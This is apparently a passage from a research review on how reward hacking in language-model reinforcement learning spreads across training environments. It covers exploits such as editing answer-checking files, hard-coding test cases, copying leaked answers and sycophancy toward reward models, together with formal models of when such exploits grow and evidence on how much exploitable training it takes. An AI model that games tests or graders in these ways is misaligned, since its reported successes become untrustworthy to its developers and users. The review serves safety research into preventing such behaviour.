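Marks and colleagues also told the model about new biases after training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like text formatted as code. It then answered a question about a different article, on solar panels, and put part of its answer in a needless code block. To check whether the model was copying any preference it read about, they repeated the test with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The trained model responded more strongly to the preferences of reward models, whereas before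 the rewards began it had responded almost equally to both.

A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would probably do neither of these things. But the spread depended heavily on the documents. When Marks and colleagues gave the same rewards without the documents, the model exploited the biases much less. Knowledge of the grader had little effect without the rewards.

The documents also made the connection between the biases unusually clear by attributing all 52 to reward models and tracing them to the same fictional study. This gave the model an obvious common explanation for the 47 biases that were rewarded. Real training environments have many kinds of flaws, and a model may know about some of them only in general terms. The experiment shows that, under favourable conditions, a model can learn to satisfy a grader in ways beyond the exploits it was rewarded for.

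An error in the demonstrations might have helped too. Marks and colleagues had failed to remove a section of hidden reasoning, where the biases were discussed, from 44 of about 70,000 demonstrations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also learned to satisfy reward models in a version of the experiment without demonstrations. Demonstrations proved useful mainly for getting the model to try the rewarded behaviour in the first place.

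### Similarity of the task and visibility of the grader

The tests differ both in how much they resemble the training and in how easily the model can tell what earns reward.

| Held-out test | What it shares with the training | How the model can learn what earns reward | Hacking or loophole-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench (Yudelson and Ivanov) | Coding and many exploits | It can read the tests | Much more |
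| HumanEval (*Countdown-Code*) | Coding, but not the exploits | Some tests are visible | 3% to 38% in one model |
| `log_hacks` (Yudelson and Ivanov) | Similar to part of the training | It has to work it out | Less than expected |
| `maze` (Yudelson and Ivanov) | Access to files | It has to find the reward file | Rare, but successful once it finds the file |
| Fictional regulations (Liu and colleagues) | Prompt format and simulator | The prompt gives the scoring rules | Higher recall of loopholes |
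| Five held-back biases (Marks and colleagues) | Ordinary chat | It read about them in documents | Substantially more |

The grader's visibility explains these results better than similarity to the training does, provided that visibility includes what a model already knows about grading. The `log_hacks` environment resembled the training but produced less hacking than expected, while the fictional regulations shared no subject matter with the historical ones. Marks and colleagues' model couldn't see a grader when it wrote a poem, but it had read what reward models supposedly prefer.

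This pattern fits a general habit of hacking, since models with such a habit would hack more wherever they could identify the grader. But visible graders are also easier to exploit, so the same pattern could appear if a model had learned only techniques and needed to see where to apply them. In coding tests, readable test files both show the model how it is graded and give it a way to cheat. Only the results on fictional biases clearly distinguish a general tendency from a set of rewarded techniques, and those biases involve behaviours that need no technical skill.

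A stronger test would give a model trained only on coding exploits a task from another field, with a visible grader and a flaw unlike any in the training. Yudelson and Ivanov's chess test and the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks come closest. Both showed limited spread, which supports the toolkit view for those two models. Few experiments cross between fields so completely, although the earlier study of sycophancy and code tests did.

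None of these experiments compares the model with a copy trained for as long on the same tasks with sound graders, so none has a full control for the rise in hacking on new tasks. This matters because studies of o3 found that it became more reward-seeking while OpenAI observed very little successful hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained copies with the exploits disabled, but used them to study wider misconduct. They have published some of their models. Running ImpossibleBench on a hacking model and its matching copy would measure how much of the rise comes from the rewarded exploits, and would take much less compute than a new training run.

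## How rewards from a few environments can change behaviour in the rest

Every environment in a training mix updates the same weights, so a reward earned in one can change what the model does in the others. Exploits rewarded by flawed graders compete with honest attempts rewarded by sound ones. Which behaviour becomes more common across the mix depends partly on how many graders have flaws, how hard the tasks with sound graders are, how often the model already tries exploits, and how much an update from one environment affects behaviour in another.

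### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average level of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models. The population is all the attempts a model might make. Each training update acts like a new generation because it makes some attempts more likely and others less.

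Let *z* be the trait score of one attempt, for example 1 if it uses an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w* be the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and let *T* be the average of *z* over all attempts, which in this example is the hack rate. Then

Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* Δ*z*].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the update tends to raise the probability of attempts that use the exploit. The transmission term measures changes in the score of a fixed attempt. This term is zero for an exploit that is visible in the text, because a program that overwrites its tests does so whichever version of the model wrote it.

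Suppose that 1 attempt in 16 uses an exploit, and that an update makes those attempts 1.3 times as likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the other attempts become 0.98 times as likely. The hack rate rises from 6.25% to 8.125%, an increase equal to the covariance, 0.01875. If no attempt uses the exploit, *z* is always 0 and so is the covariance, even if the grader would have rewarded the exploit highly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point about a model's motives, which a reward function can evaluate only if the model acts on them during training. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice an exploit avoids reinforcement when it is too rare to appear among the attempts sampled in training.

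Reward enters the equation only through *w*, so a trait can spread without any grader rewarding it if it tends to accompany success. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and spotted coats. Reasoning about how a grader works could spread the same way, by accompanying exploits or honest successes.

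One of their experiments resembles a partly faulty training mix. They trained a very small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run. Only correct answers earned reward. They then tested the models on 512 questions where the suggestion was always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The other models, including those trained without suggestions, almost entirely ignored them. In the 50% run, the model learned to copy the suggestion even though copying gave the wrong answer on half of the training questions.

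The Price equation accounted for these changes to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the model always copies the suggestion. Close agreement is expected, because the equation is true by definition when the trait score of each attempt is fixed. The experiment shows that researchers can estimate the covariance from a manageable number of samples. They need the updated model to calculate *w*, so they can use the equation only to explain a change after it has happened.

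Transmission matters when researchers track something inside the model. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model as it learned to solve word problems. When training could change the whole network, transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change in the five features that had originally accompanied correct answers, and 2% as large as the total change in the five that had accompanied wrong ones. A developer who detects hacking from a model's internal activity could therefore mistake a change in how the model represents hacking for a change in how often it hacks.

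The covariance also doesn't show why exploits became more likely. A faulty grader may have rewarded them, or they may have accompanied some useful habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports verifying the framework across several training pipelines and models. The researchers hope that developers can use such measurements to remove the causes of misaligned traits, and that the field can use them to settle some debates that are now only qualitative.

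### How an update reaches other attempts

A reward in one environment can affect another only if the two share something in the model's weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this. If training updates the model on attempt *j*, the log-probability of another attempt *i* changes by approximately

η *A*ⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ,

where η is the learning rate and *A*ⱼ is the advantage of attempt *j*, a measure of how much better it scored than the other attempts at the same task. The coupling *K*ᵢⱼ compares two directions in the space of weights: the one that would make *i* more likely and the one that would make *j* more likely. If they point roughly the same way, rewarding *j* also makes *i* more likely. If they point in opposite ways, rewarding *j* makes *i* less likely, and if they are unrelated, *i* hardly changes.

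Huang and colleagues measured the coupling between correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. It was much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. The formula applies whenever both attempts depend on the same weights, so it also covers attempts in different environments, although they didn't measure coupling there.

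This makes the dispute between the habit and toolkit views more precise. One exploit might copy a leaked answer, while another ends a program before its tests run. If the reasoning behind them is similar enough to couple them strongly, rewarding either will encourage both, as the habit view predicts. If they behave like two different methods of solving an equation, rewarding one will leave the other unchanged or suppress it. Measuring the coupling between exploits in different environments would test the two views directly, without a long training run.

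### When an exploit pays across the mix

This illustration uses invented numbers. A share *f* of the training mix is exploitable, and honest attempts succeed at rate *s* in every environment. The exploit always passes a faulty grader and always fails a sound one. The model can't distinguish the environments, so it uses the exploit equally often in all of them.

Replacing an honest attempt with the exploit gains 1 − *s* on average in an exploitable environment and loses *s* in a sound one. Across the mix, average reward changes by

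*f*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *f*)*s* = *f* − *s*.

Training moves the model towards higher average reward, so hacking grows when *f* is greater than *s*. If a tenth of the mix is exploitable, hacking raises average reward when honest work succeeds 5% of the time, but lowers it substantially when honest work succeeds half the time. Faults that are harmless in a mix of easy tasks can therefore be dangerous in a mix of hard ones. Some builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed accept tasks with a pass rate as low as 2–3%. If every task in the mix had a 3% pass rate, hacking would raise average reward once the exploitable share passed 3%.

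The threshold also changes during training. As a model improves, *s* and the threshold rise, so an exploit that increased expected reward early in the run may stop doing so. But if developers keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, both stay low.

The arithmetic experiment with suggested answers is a rough check on the rule that copying should earn more reward when the suggestion is right more often than the model. The switch to copying occurred at a suggestion accuracy somewhere between 25% and 50%. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, and the model had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left little room for working. Its own starting accuracy was therefore plausibly between 25% and 50% too, which would fit the rule. A sharper test would be to make the questions easier or harder and see whether the switch moved accordingly.

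Often the model doesn't have to choose between the exploit and honest work, as we have assumed so far, because it can try the exploit first and work honestly if that fails. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs can search the project's history for the official fix, which takes one command, and start work as usual if it finds nothing. If the search doesn't reduce the reward from honest work, the model earns more in exploitable environments and the same elsewhere. Average reward then changes by *f*(1 − *s*), which is positive for any *f* above zero.

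| Exploitable share, *f* | Honest success rate, *s* | Exploit instead of honest work | Exploit first, then honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 | +0.0095 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.49 | +0.005 |

A positive average gain doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will spread within a run of ordinary length. At a 1% share and a 50% success rate, the gain is half a percentage point of reward, which random variation between attempts could easily hide. But sound graders can't remove the behaviour if looking for a fault and failing to find one never lowers the score.

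Most exploits use some of an agent's limited time and tokens. If trying the exploit first lowers the honest success rate by *c*, the change in average reward becomes *f*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *f*)*c*. With *f* at 0.10 and *s* at 0.50, the exploit lowers average reward once *c* exceeds 5.6 percentage points. With *f* at 0.01, the threshold is about half a point. When faults are rare, a small penalty for long attempts could therefore determine whether the exploit raises average reward, and Yudelson and Ivanov suspected that such a penalty kept their models from exploring. If the developer could detect every attempted exploit, a penalty of λ for each would lower the gain by λ.

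### How comparison within a group changes the weights

Many training methods convert each attempt's reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If *k* of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((16 − *k*)/*k*) and each failure gets −√(*k*/(16 − *k*)).

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
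|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None |

An exploit that produces the only success in its group gets an advantage of about 3.9. On a sound task where one honest attempt succeeds, a failed exploit gets only −0.26, so it takes 15 such failures to cancel the one successful exploit. Sound tasks that the model can't solve give no signal against exploits, yet they count towards the sound share of the mix. If 90% of the mix has sound graders, the share that corrects the model may be much smaller.

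If tasks are equally hard everywhere, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the threshold, so it does not always favour exploits. Training still favours a rare exploit only when *f* exceeds *s*, because a rare honest success on an equally hard task gets the same large advantage.

The threshold changes if the exploitable tasks are harder than the rest. Suppose they are impossible to pass honestly, while the model solves the sound ones half the time. By average reward, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart gains from the exploit only when more than a third of the tasks are exploitable. With group comparison, a lone exploit gets an advantage of 3.87 on an impossible task and averages −0.97 on a sound one, so it gains once the exploitable share passes about 20%. Repairing an impossible task therefore helps more than repairing one the model usually passes honestly.

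### Why the starting rate matters

Whether an exploit pays determines the direction of change, but its speed depends on how often the model already tries it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict this. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behaviour and *L* its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). Then

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π),

where *g* is the number of standard deviations by which the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The Beam model's developers fitted this constant to a single run. They report that the starting rate and the reward advantage together predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately than the starting rate alone. They studied alignment-relevant behaviours in general, so their result supports the formula without testing it on exploits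 in particular.

Under this formula, the log-odds of an exploit that appears in 1 attempt in 1,000 grow about 90 times more slowly than those of an equally rewarded exploit that appears in 1 attempt in 10. A rare exploit could stay almost invisible for most of a run and then spread quickly. The formula also fits Golechha and colleagues' finding that their GPT-OSS models failed to learn exploits they had only read about. Geodesic, a research group that studies how earlier training shapes reinforcement learning, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

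Training can also favour an honest method if it starts out more common than the exploit. In the `is_prime` example, all six successes get the same advantage, but the correct method appears five times as often as the hard-coded answer, so training reinforces it five times as much. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training eventually concentrates almost all the probability for a question on a single strategy. This is likely to be an honest method if the model can already solve the task, even if the grader would also accept an exploit, whereas only exploits earn reward on a task the model can't solve.

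### If the model can tell environments apart

The threshold of *f* = *s* assumes that a reward for an exploit has the same effect everywhere. Suppose instead that an update from an exploitable environment affects hacking in the sound ones only *q* times as strongly as an update from the sound ones themselves. If *q* is 1, the model makes no distinction, and if *q* is 0, it keeps them entirely separate. Starting from equal hack rates everywhere, and again judging by average reward, hacking will grow in the sound environments when *qf*(1 − *s*) exceeds (1 − *f*)*s*, or

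*f* > *s* / (*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 0.05, the threshold is 5% when *q* is 1, about 10% when *q* is 0.5 and 34% when *q* is 0.1. Even partial separation can protect the sound environments from a moderate number of faults.

The exploitable environments may also stop reinforcing hacking. Once every attempt in them uses the exploit, all attempts score 1, and comparing them provides no training signal. The sound environments can continue to discourage hacking as long as some honest attempts succeed. Hacking in the sound environments might therefore rise in the middle of a run and fall by the end, in which case a developer who tested only the finished model would miss it.

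How far reward hacking spreads depends largely on which distinction the model learns between tasks. Qi and colleagues' model limited its misconduct to graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it normally refused to help with a terrorist plot, but helped when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Distinguishing graded from ungraded tasks does little to protect the sound environments in a training mix, because they also have visible graders.

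A model has to recognise faulty environments to confine an exploit to them. It might recognise them by something superficial, such as the wording of prompts in one faulty task collection, and the exploit would then probably stay in that collection. Or it might inspect each grader and cheat only where it finds a flaw. This second policy loses no reward in sound environments, so it increases total reward however small the share of exploitable environments. The model would have a low hack rate in sound environments because they contain nothing to exploit, but it would cheat in a new environment as soon as it found a flaw. The hack rate in sound environments is therefore an incomplete measure of spread unless it also counts searches for flaws.

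### Diversity and general strategies

A training mix with many kinds of environment may favour reasoning about reward over tricks that work in only one environment, because rewards from all the environments can reinforce such reasoning. In Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model", a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select that pattern. Redwood Research adds that the final result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with.

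*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviours that earn high reward without any thought about reward. When training is more diverse, reward-seeking can start from a lower probability and still dominate. If starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. For reward-seeking to still dominate after each tenfold drop in its starting probability, diversity must therefore be multiplied by about the same factor each time.

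A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that this works only if updates to the general reasoning carry over from one environment to another, which nobody has yet measured there. The commenter also pointed to how quickly a strategy improves with practice. Explicit reasoning about reward may earn little reward at first and still win out over other strategies, because the model can apply what it learns in one environment to the next.

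Yudelson and Ivanov's models seem to be a counterexample, since they mainly learned a set of techniques from varied environments. But the toy model doesn't show how much diversity a real model would need, and weak coupling between different exploits would also explain the result.

### Held-out environments do not push back

A model is not trained on its attempts in a held-out environment, so repeated failures there do not make an exploit less likely. The same is true of a released model's work for its users, unless the developer later trains on that work.

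Behaviour in a held-out environment therefore changes only through updates from the training environments, and the change depends on how strongly the held-out environment is coupled to each part of the mix. In the illustration where a tenth of the mix is exploitable and half of honest attempts succeed, the exploitable environments push hacking up by 0.05 and the sound ones push it down by 0.45. Hacking in the held-out environment would rise only if it were more than nine times as strongly coupled to the exploitable environments as to the sound ones. If only 5% of honest attempts succeed, the exploitable environments push hacking up by 0.095 and the sound ones push it down by 0.045. Hacking would then rise unless the held-out environment were at least about 2.1 times as strongly coupled to the sound environments as to the exploitable ones.

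A hack rate can therefore fall in training and rise in a test. This may happen in practice on ImpossibleBench, where the model can often read the tests and honest work never passes. These features probably make it more like the exploitable training environments than the sound ones, so the model's behaviour there may reflect most of the encouragement to hack and little of the correction. That makes ImpossibleBench a sensitive test for transfer but a poor guide to how often the same model would hack on ordinary work.

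Evidence suggests that rewarding good conduct in a small part of a training mix can change behaviour well outside that part. OpenAI added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a realistic reinforcement learning run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of reward hacking, which have little in common with health advice.

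Exploits may not spread between environments as easily as honesty does. Honesty seldom lowers a model's reward on a task with a sound grader, so training on the rest of the mix does little to discourage it. A failed exploit, however, does lower the reward wherever honest work would have succeeded. This difference is smallest for exploits that a model can try without penalty before it starts the real work.

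## How much exploitable training it takes: the published measurements

The rule that hacking grows once the exploitable share exceeds the honest success rate comes from arithmetic on made-up numbers. Testing it would require training copies of one model on mixes of environments that differ only in their exploitable share, then measuring how often each copy hacks in held-out environments. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Three searches of the preprint archive arXiv found none, but they did not cover company blogs, forums or news reports. Published studies have instead varied other plausible measures of the amount of exploitable training, and few tested the models on anything new.

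### What counts as a dose

An experimenter can change the dose of exploitable training in at least five ways: through the exploitable share of the training mix, the fraction of rewarded attempts that are hacks, the length of training, the variety of exploits, and the model's prior knowledge of them. Even if the exploitable share is fixed at a tenth, the other four can vary. The model might hack in one exploitable attempt out of a thousand or in nearly all of them, and training might last a hundred updates or ten thousand. The faulty graders might all have the same bug or each have a different one, and the model might have read about the exploits beforehand or have to discover them.

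Published comparisons of different exploitable shares mostly cover the two extremes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of the wider misconduct that can follow reward hacking, describes training models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and control models on a version with every known exploit patched, so it covers only shares of 100% and 0%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes a mixture. It compares GPT-OSS 20b trained only on exploitable environments with the same model trained on a mix of exploitable environments and tasks that teach a written set of principles. But the added tasks reward good conduct, so their effect could come from what they teach rather than from the lower exploitable share.

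The exploitable share of training also changes during a real run. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories while their model was training. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than exploits, but any single figure for the exploitable share would still be an average over the run.

The fraction of rewarded attempts that are hacks is closer to what training reinforces. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on faulty graders, defines it as

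*q* = *p*_H / (*p*_G + *p*_H),

where *p*_G is the share of attempts that are correct and *p*_H is the share that the grader wrongly accepts. In the early CodeWorld run, where 12% of attempts copied a leaked answer, *q* was 43%. An experimenter can't set *q* directly, however, because it depends on what the model does. If 10% of attempts are hacks and another 10% succeed honestly, *q* is 50%. If the model then improves until 40% succeed honestly, *q* falls to 20% without any drop in hacking. A high *q* may cause hacking elsewhere, or it may only be another sign that the model was prone to hack.

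### Many different faults or one fault repeated

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) come closest to measuring the missing curve in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 multiplication questions from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each question had its own wrong answer, in others groups of questions shared one, and at the extreme all 64 shared the same one. The grader made the same number of errors in every run.

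The network was small enough for Li and colleagues to calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers that the grader would accept. Afterwards, their share was 2.5% on average when each question had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% when all the questions shared one.

The cause is the shared weights. When the grader rejects an answer to one question, training makes that answer less likely on that question and, to some extent, on others. If the grader accepts a wrong answer on only one question, training on the other 63 makes that answer less likely there too. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each question its own separate parameters. The number of questions on which the same wrong answer was accepted then no longer mattered.

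They also derived a formula for the push. Under simplifying assumptions, the main term in the change of a wrong answer's log-odds, relative to the correct answer, is

κ*p*(*u* − *V*).

Here *u* is the share of questions that accept the wrong answer, *V* is the network's current pass rate, *p* is the wrong answer's probability, and κ measures how strongly an update on one question carries over to another. The wrong answer becomes more common when *u* is greater than *V*. This condition has the same form as the threshold for the exploitable share. Because *V* rises as the network learns, training can make a wrong answer more common at first and less common later.

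The experiment does not confirm that threshold. Li and colleagues say that their network violates the formula's assumptions and that the formula doesn't predict where suppression turns into growth. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. When all 64 questions shared a wrong answer, that answer's share of accepted answers rose by 3 percentage points at the selected learning rate and by 60 points at three times that rate. At the selected rate, ten runs that differed only by chance ended with shares between 2% and 56%, and the median of 11% was slightly below the starting level.

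All 64 questions were exploitable in every run, but the runs differed in how similar the faults were. If the result holds for large models, two training mixes with the same exploitable share could lead to very different behavior. A bug in shared testing code, like the one that let OpenAI's agents end a program early, should survive training far better than unrelated leaks affecting the same number of tasks.

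Li and colleagues also compared the two factors by varying the number of questions that shared a wrong answer and the grader's error rate, each by a factor of eight. The number of questions sharing a wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how hacking changed, and the error rate explained 12%. In another test, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic grader errors on a simple task, also reports that a grader's overall error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome of training.

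### Hacks among the examples a model imitates

*Countdown-Code* varies how many hacks a model is shown before reinforcement learning. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but the model can also edit the file that checks its answer. Before reinforcement learning, three small models each imitated 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All then received the same reinforcement learning, in an environment where the exploit always worked.

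A higher proportion of hacks in the training mixture generally made hacking start sooner, and in two of the models it also raised the final rate. After the 5% mixture, hacking levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. After the other two mixtures, it reached roughly 45–52% in both. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% after any of the three mixtures, so the proportion affected only the speed.

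The study's other runs show that the honest examples mattered too. A Qwen2.5-3B model, apparently the same one, hacked in about 60% of attempts after reinforcement learning alone, much more often than when it had also imitated 100 hacks and 1,900 honest solutions. Llama-3.2-3B reached its 80% after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, but stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,600. Here the proportion of hacks mattered more than their number, although the larger set also contained far more honest examples.

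*Countdown-Code* contrasts its findings with a 2025 data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which reported that a fixed number of harmful examples was enough to poison a model, however large the dataset. The disagreement affects whether a developer can dilute a few faulty environments with sound ones. Dilution can work if the proportion of harmful examples matters, but if the number matters, it does little good in a long training run, because the model will eventually be rewarded for enough hacks anyway.

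These rates all come from the Countdown task, where hacking earned reward, so they do not measure transfer. The HumanEval tests used only models that had imitated a single mixture, with 1.2% hacks. *Countdown-Code* also reports held-out results for a second series, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for a hack. As the reward fell, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate dropped from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

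That is the clearest published dose-response result for transfer. The experiment varied the size of the reward, not the number of faulty environments. The smaller rewards also reduced hacking during training to below 20%, so training reinforced fewer hacks in those models and reinforced each one less strongly.

Other experiments, such as those in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, supply prior knowledge through the prompt or invented documents but do not vary the amount.

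### Mixtures of good and bad fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning gives experimenters much better control over how much bad training data a model sees. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. The bad answers were insecure code in one series and subtly wrong health advice in the other. They then asked the model 44 questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and measured how often its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

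Such answers appeared once 25% of the health examples were bad, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a safe lower limit, because much smaller fractions of poisoned data changed models' behaviour in earlier work.

They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text, became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the 44 questions. The same component was more active in a model that OpenAI had trained to hack coding tasks, which also scored 0%. A flat stretch at the bottom of a dose-response curve may therefore mean only that the test can't yet detect the change.

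These percentages do not convert into shares of environments. In fine-tuning, the model imitates every example, so if 10% of the examples are bad, about 10% of what it imitates is bad throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to hack from an exploitable environment only if it hacks there. In a run with 4,096 attempts per update, 10% of them in exploitable environments, a model that hacks in one exploitable attempt out of a thousand produces about two rewarded hacks in every five updates. If it hacks in 90% of them, it produces about 370 in every update, which is 900 times as many from the same exploitable share.

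Good examples in a fine-tuning set aren't equivalent to sound training environments either. A model always learns something from a correct answer in its fine-tuning data, but it learns nothing from a sound environment when every attempt fails. The effect of a rewarded hack also depends on how the other attempts at the same task did, and fine-tuning has no such comparison.

In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own attempts, whereas Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the bad answers for their fine-tuning experiments. They suspect that a model's initial tendencies matter more in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded bad advice, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Safety training made no meaningful difference in the fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o.

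Wang and colleagues measured general misconduct, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to hack while showing almost none. A developer therefore can't conclude from the mixing data that a training mix with 20% faulty environments is safe.

### One domain or three

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* covers three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, needlessly long answers and the gaming of code tests. For each, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for high scores from a fixed reward model, with a bonus for responses that a second network, trained to detect exploits, classified as genuine.

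| Domains that rewarded hacking | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code gaming only | 58.7% | Rewarded directly |
| Sycophancy only | Rewarded directly | 28.3% |
| All three | 68.9% | 59.7% |

Training on a single other domain raised sycophancy by 22.5 points and code gaming by 24.1, which are large increases for behaviours that earned no reward. The paper takes the higher figures in the last row as a sign that experience of exploitation compounds. But training on all three domains rewards sycophancy and code gaming directly, so those figures can't show that variety increases transfer. A better test would be to train a model on code gaming and long answers for the same total time, then see whether its sycophancy exceeded 58.7%.

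The bonus for evading detection makes the results harder to apply to ordinary training, which doesn't normally include one. The bonus rewards the model for finding responses that score well and look genuine to a suspicious reader, a skill that might carry over between domains more easily than any particular exploit. The paper also reports no control trained with sound rewards.

### Why a curve over training steps is weak evidence

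Many studies plot hacking against the number of training steps. In Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, for example, hacking on some held-out tests rose as training continued. Such a plot is not necessarily a dose-response curve, with each step counting as another unit of exposure.

However, as training continues, the model collects more rewards for hacking, hacks more often, and gets better at writing code and using its tools. Any of these changes could raise its score on a held-out test, since a more skilled programmer can carry out exploits it would have bungled earlier. A model that is inclined to hack also earns more rewards for hacking, as if patients in a drug trial could choose their own doses. Rewarded hacks would therefore correlate with later hacking even if the rewards had no effect outside the environments that gave them.

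*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows that the number of training steps isn't a reliable measure of how much hacking a model has done. The study covers 325 training runs with two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most runs used 992 programming problems with the same loophole, which let the model supply its own test function. In the rest, the model could pass by hard-coding the examples shown in the prompt.

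They wanted to predict when hacking would take over, and they defined its onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A monitor could have detected hacking much earlier than that, although the paper's subtitle refers to "detectable" reward hacking.

The loophole was open throughout, but the onset of hacking varied widely. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes had a later onset. Onset came sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, probably because a rare exploit then had more chances to appear. It also tended to come sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest successes, which compete with the exploit, become scarce once the hard problems begin. This fits the rule that hacking grows when the honest success rate is low.

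SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for every problem, the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It learns from earlier runs how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on the others. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset under eight training recipes with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%. One recipe had an error of zero in both averages, probably because its runs never reached onset and were all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the averages are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

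Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the problems. In real training, hacking took over 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, even though the exploitable problems were the same. The time to onset is therefore a poor indicator of what share of the problems is exploitable.

Deng and colleagues did not test their models in held-out environments. However, their runs with identical settings diverged by chance, so at a given step some copies of the model had earned far more rewards for hacking than others. If they kept the models, anyone could test these copies on ImpossibleBench and compare the effects of different amounts of rewarded hacking after the same number of training steps. The copies' coding skills would still differ somewhat, because those that hacked less had more practice solving the tasks honestly.

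Among the measurements at several doses, only two series track behaviour outside the training tasks, and neither varies the share of faulty environments.

| What varied | Levels | Result | Tested outside the training tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sharing one accepted wrong answer (Li and colleagues) | 1 to 64, out of 64 | Wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 16.0% of accepted answers | No |
| Hacks among imitated examples (*Countdown-Code*) | 5%, 10%, 20% | Earlier hacking, and a higher final rate in two of three models | No |
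| Reward for a hack (*Countdown-Code*) | 0.25 to 1 | Hack rate on HumanEval rose from 15% to 38% | Yes |
| Bad answers in fine-tuning data (Wang and colleagues) | Several mixtures of 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers at 25% for health, 75% for code | Yes, but for misconduct, not hacking |
| Domains that reward hacking (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*) | One, three | Large rises in unrewarded domains | Only after training on one domain |
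| Order of exploitable problems (Deng and colleagues) | Eight orders | Onset 96.6% later with the four chosen orders | No |

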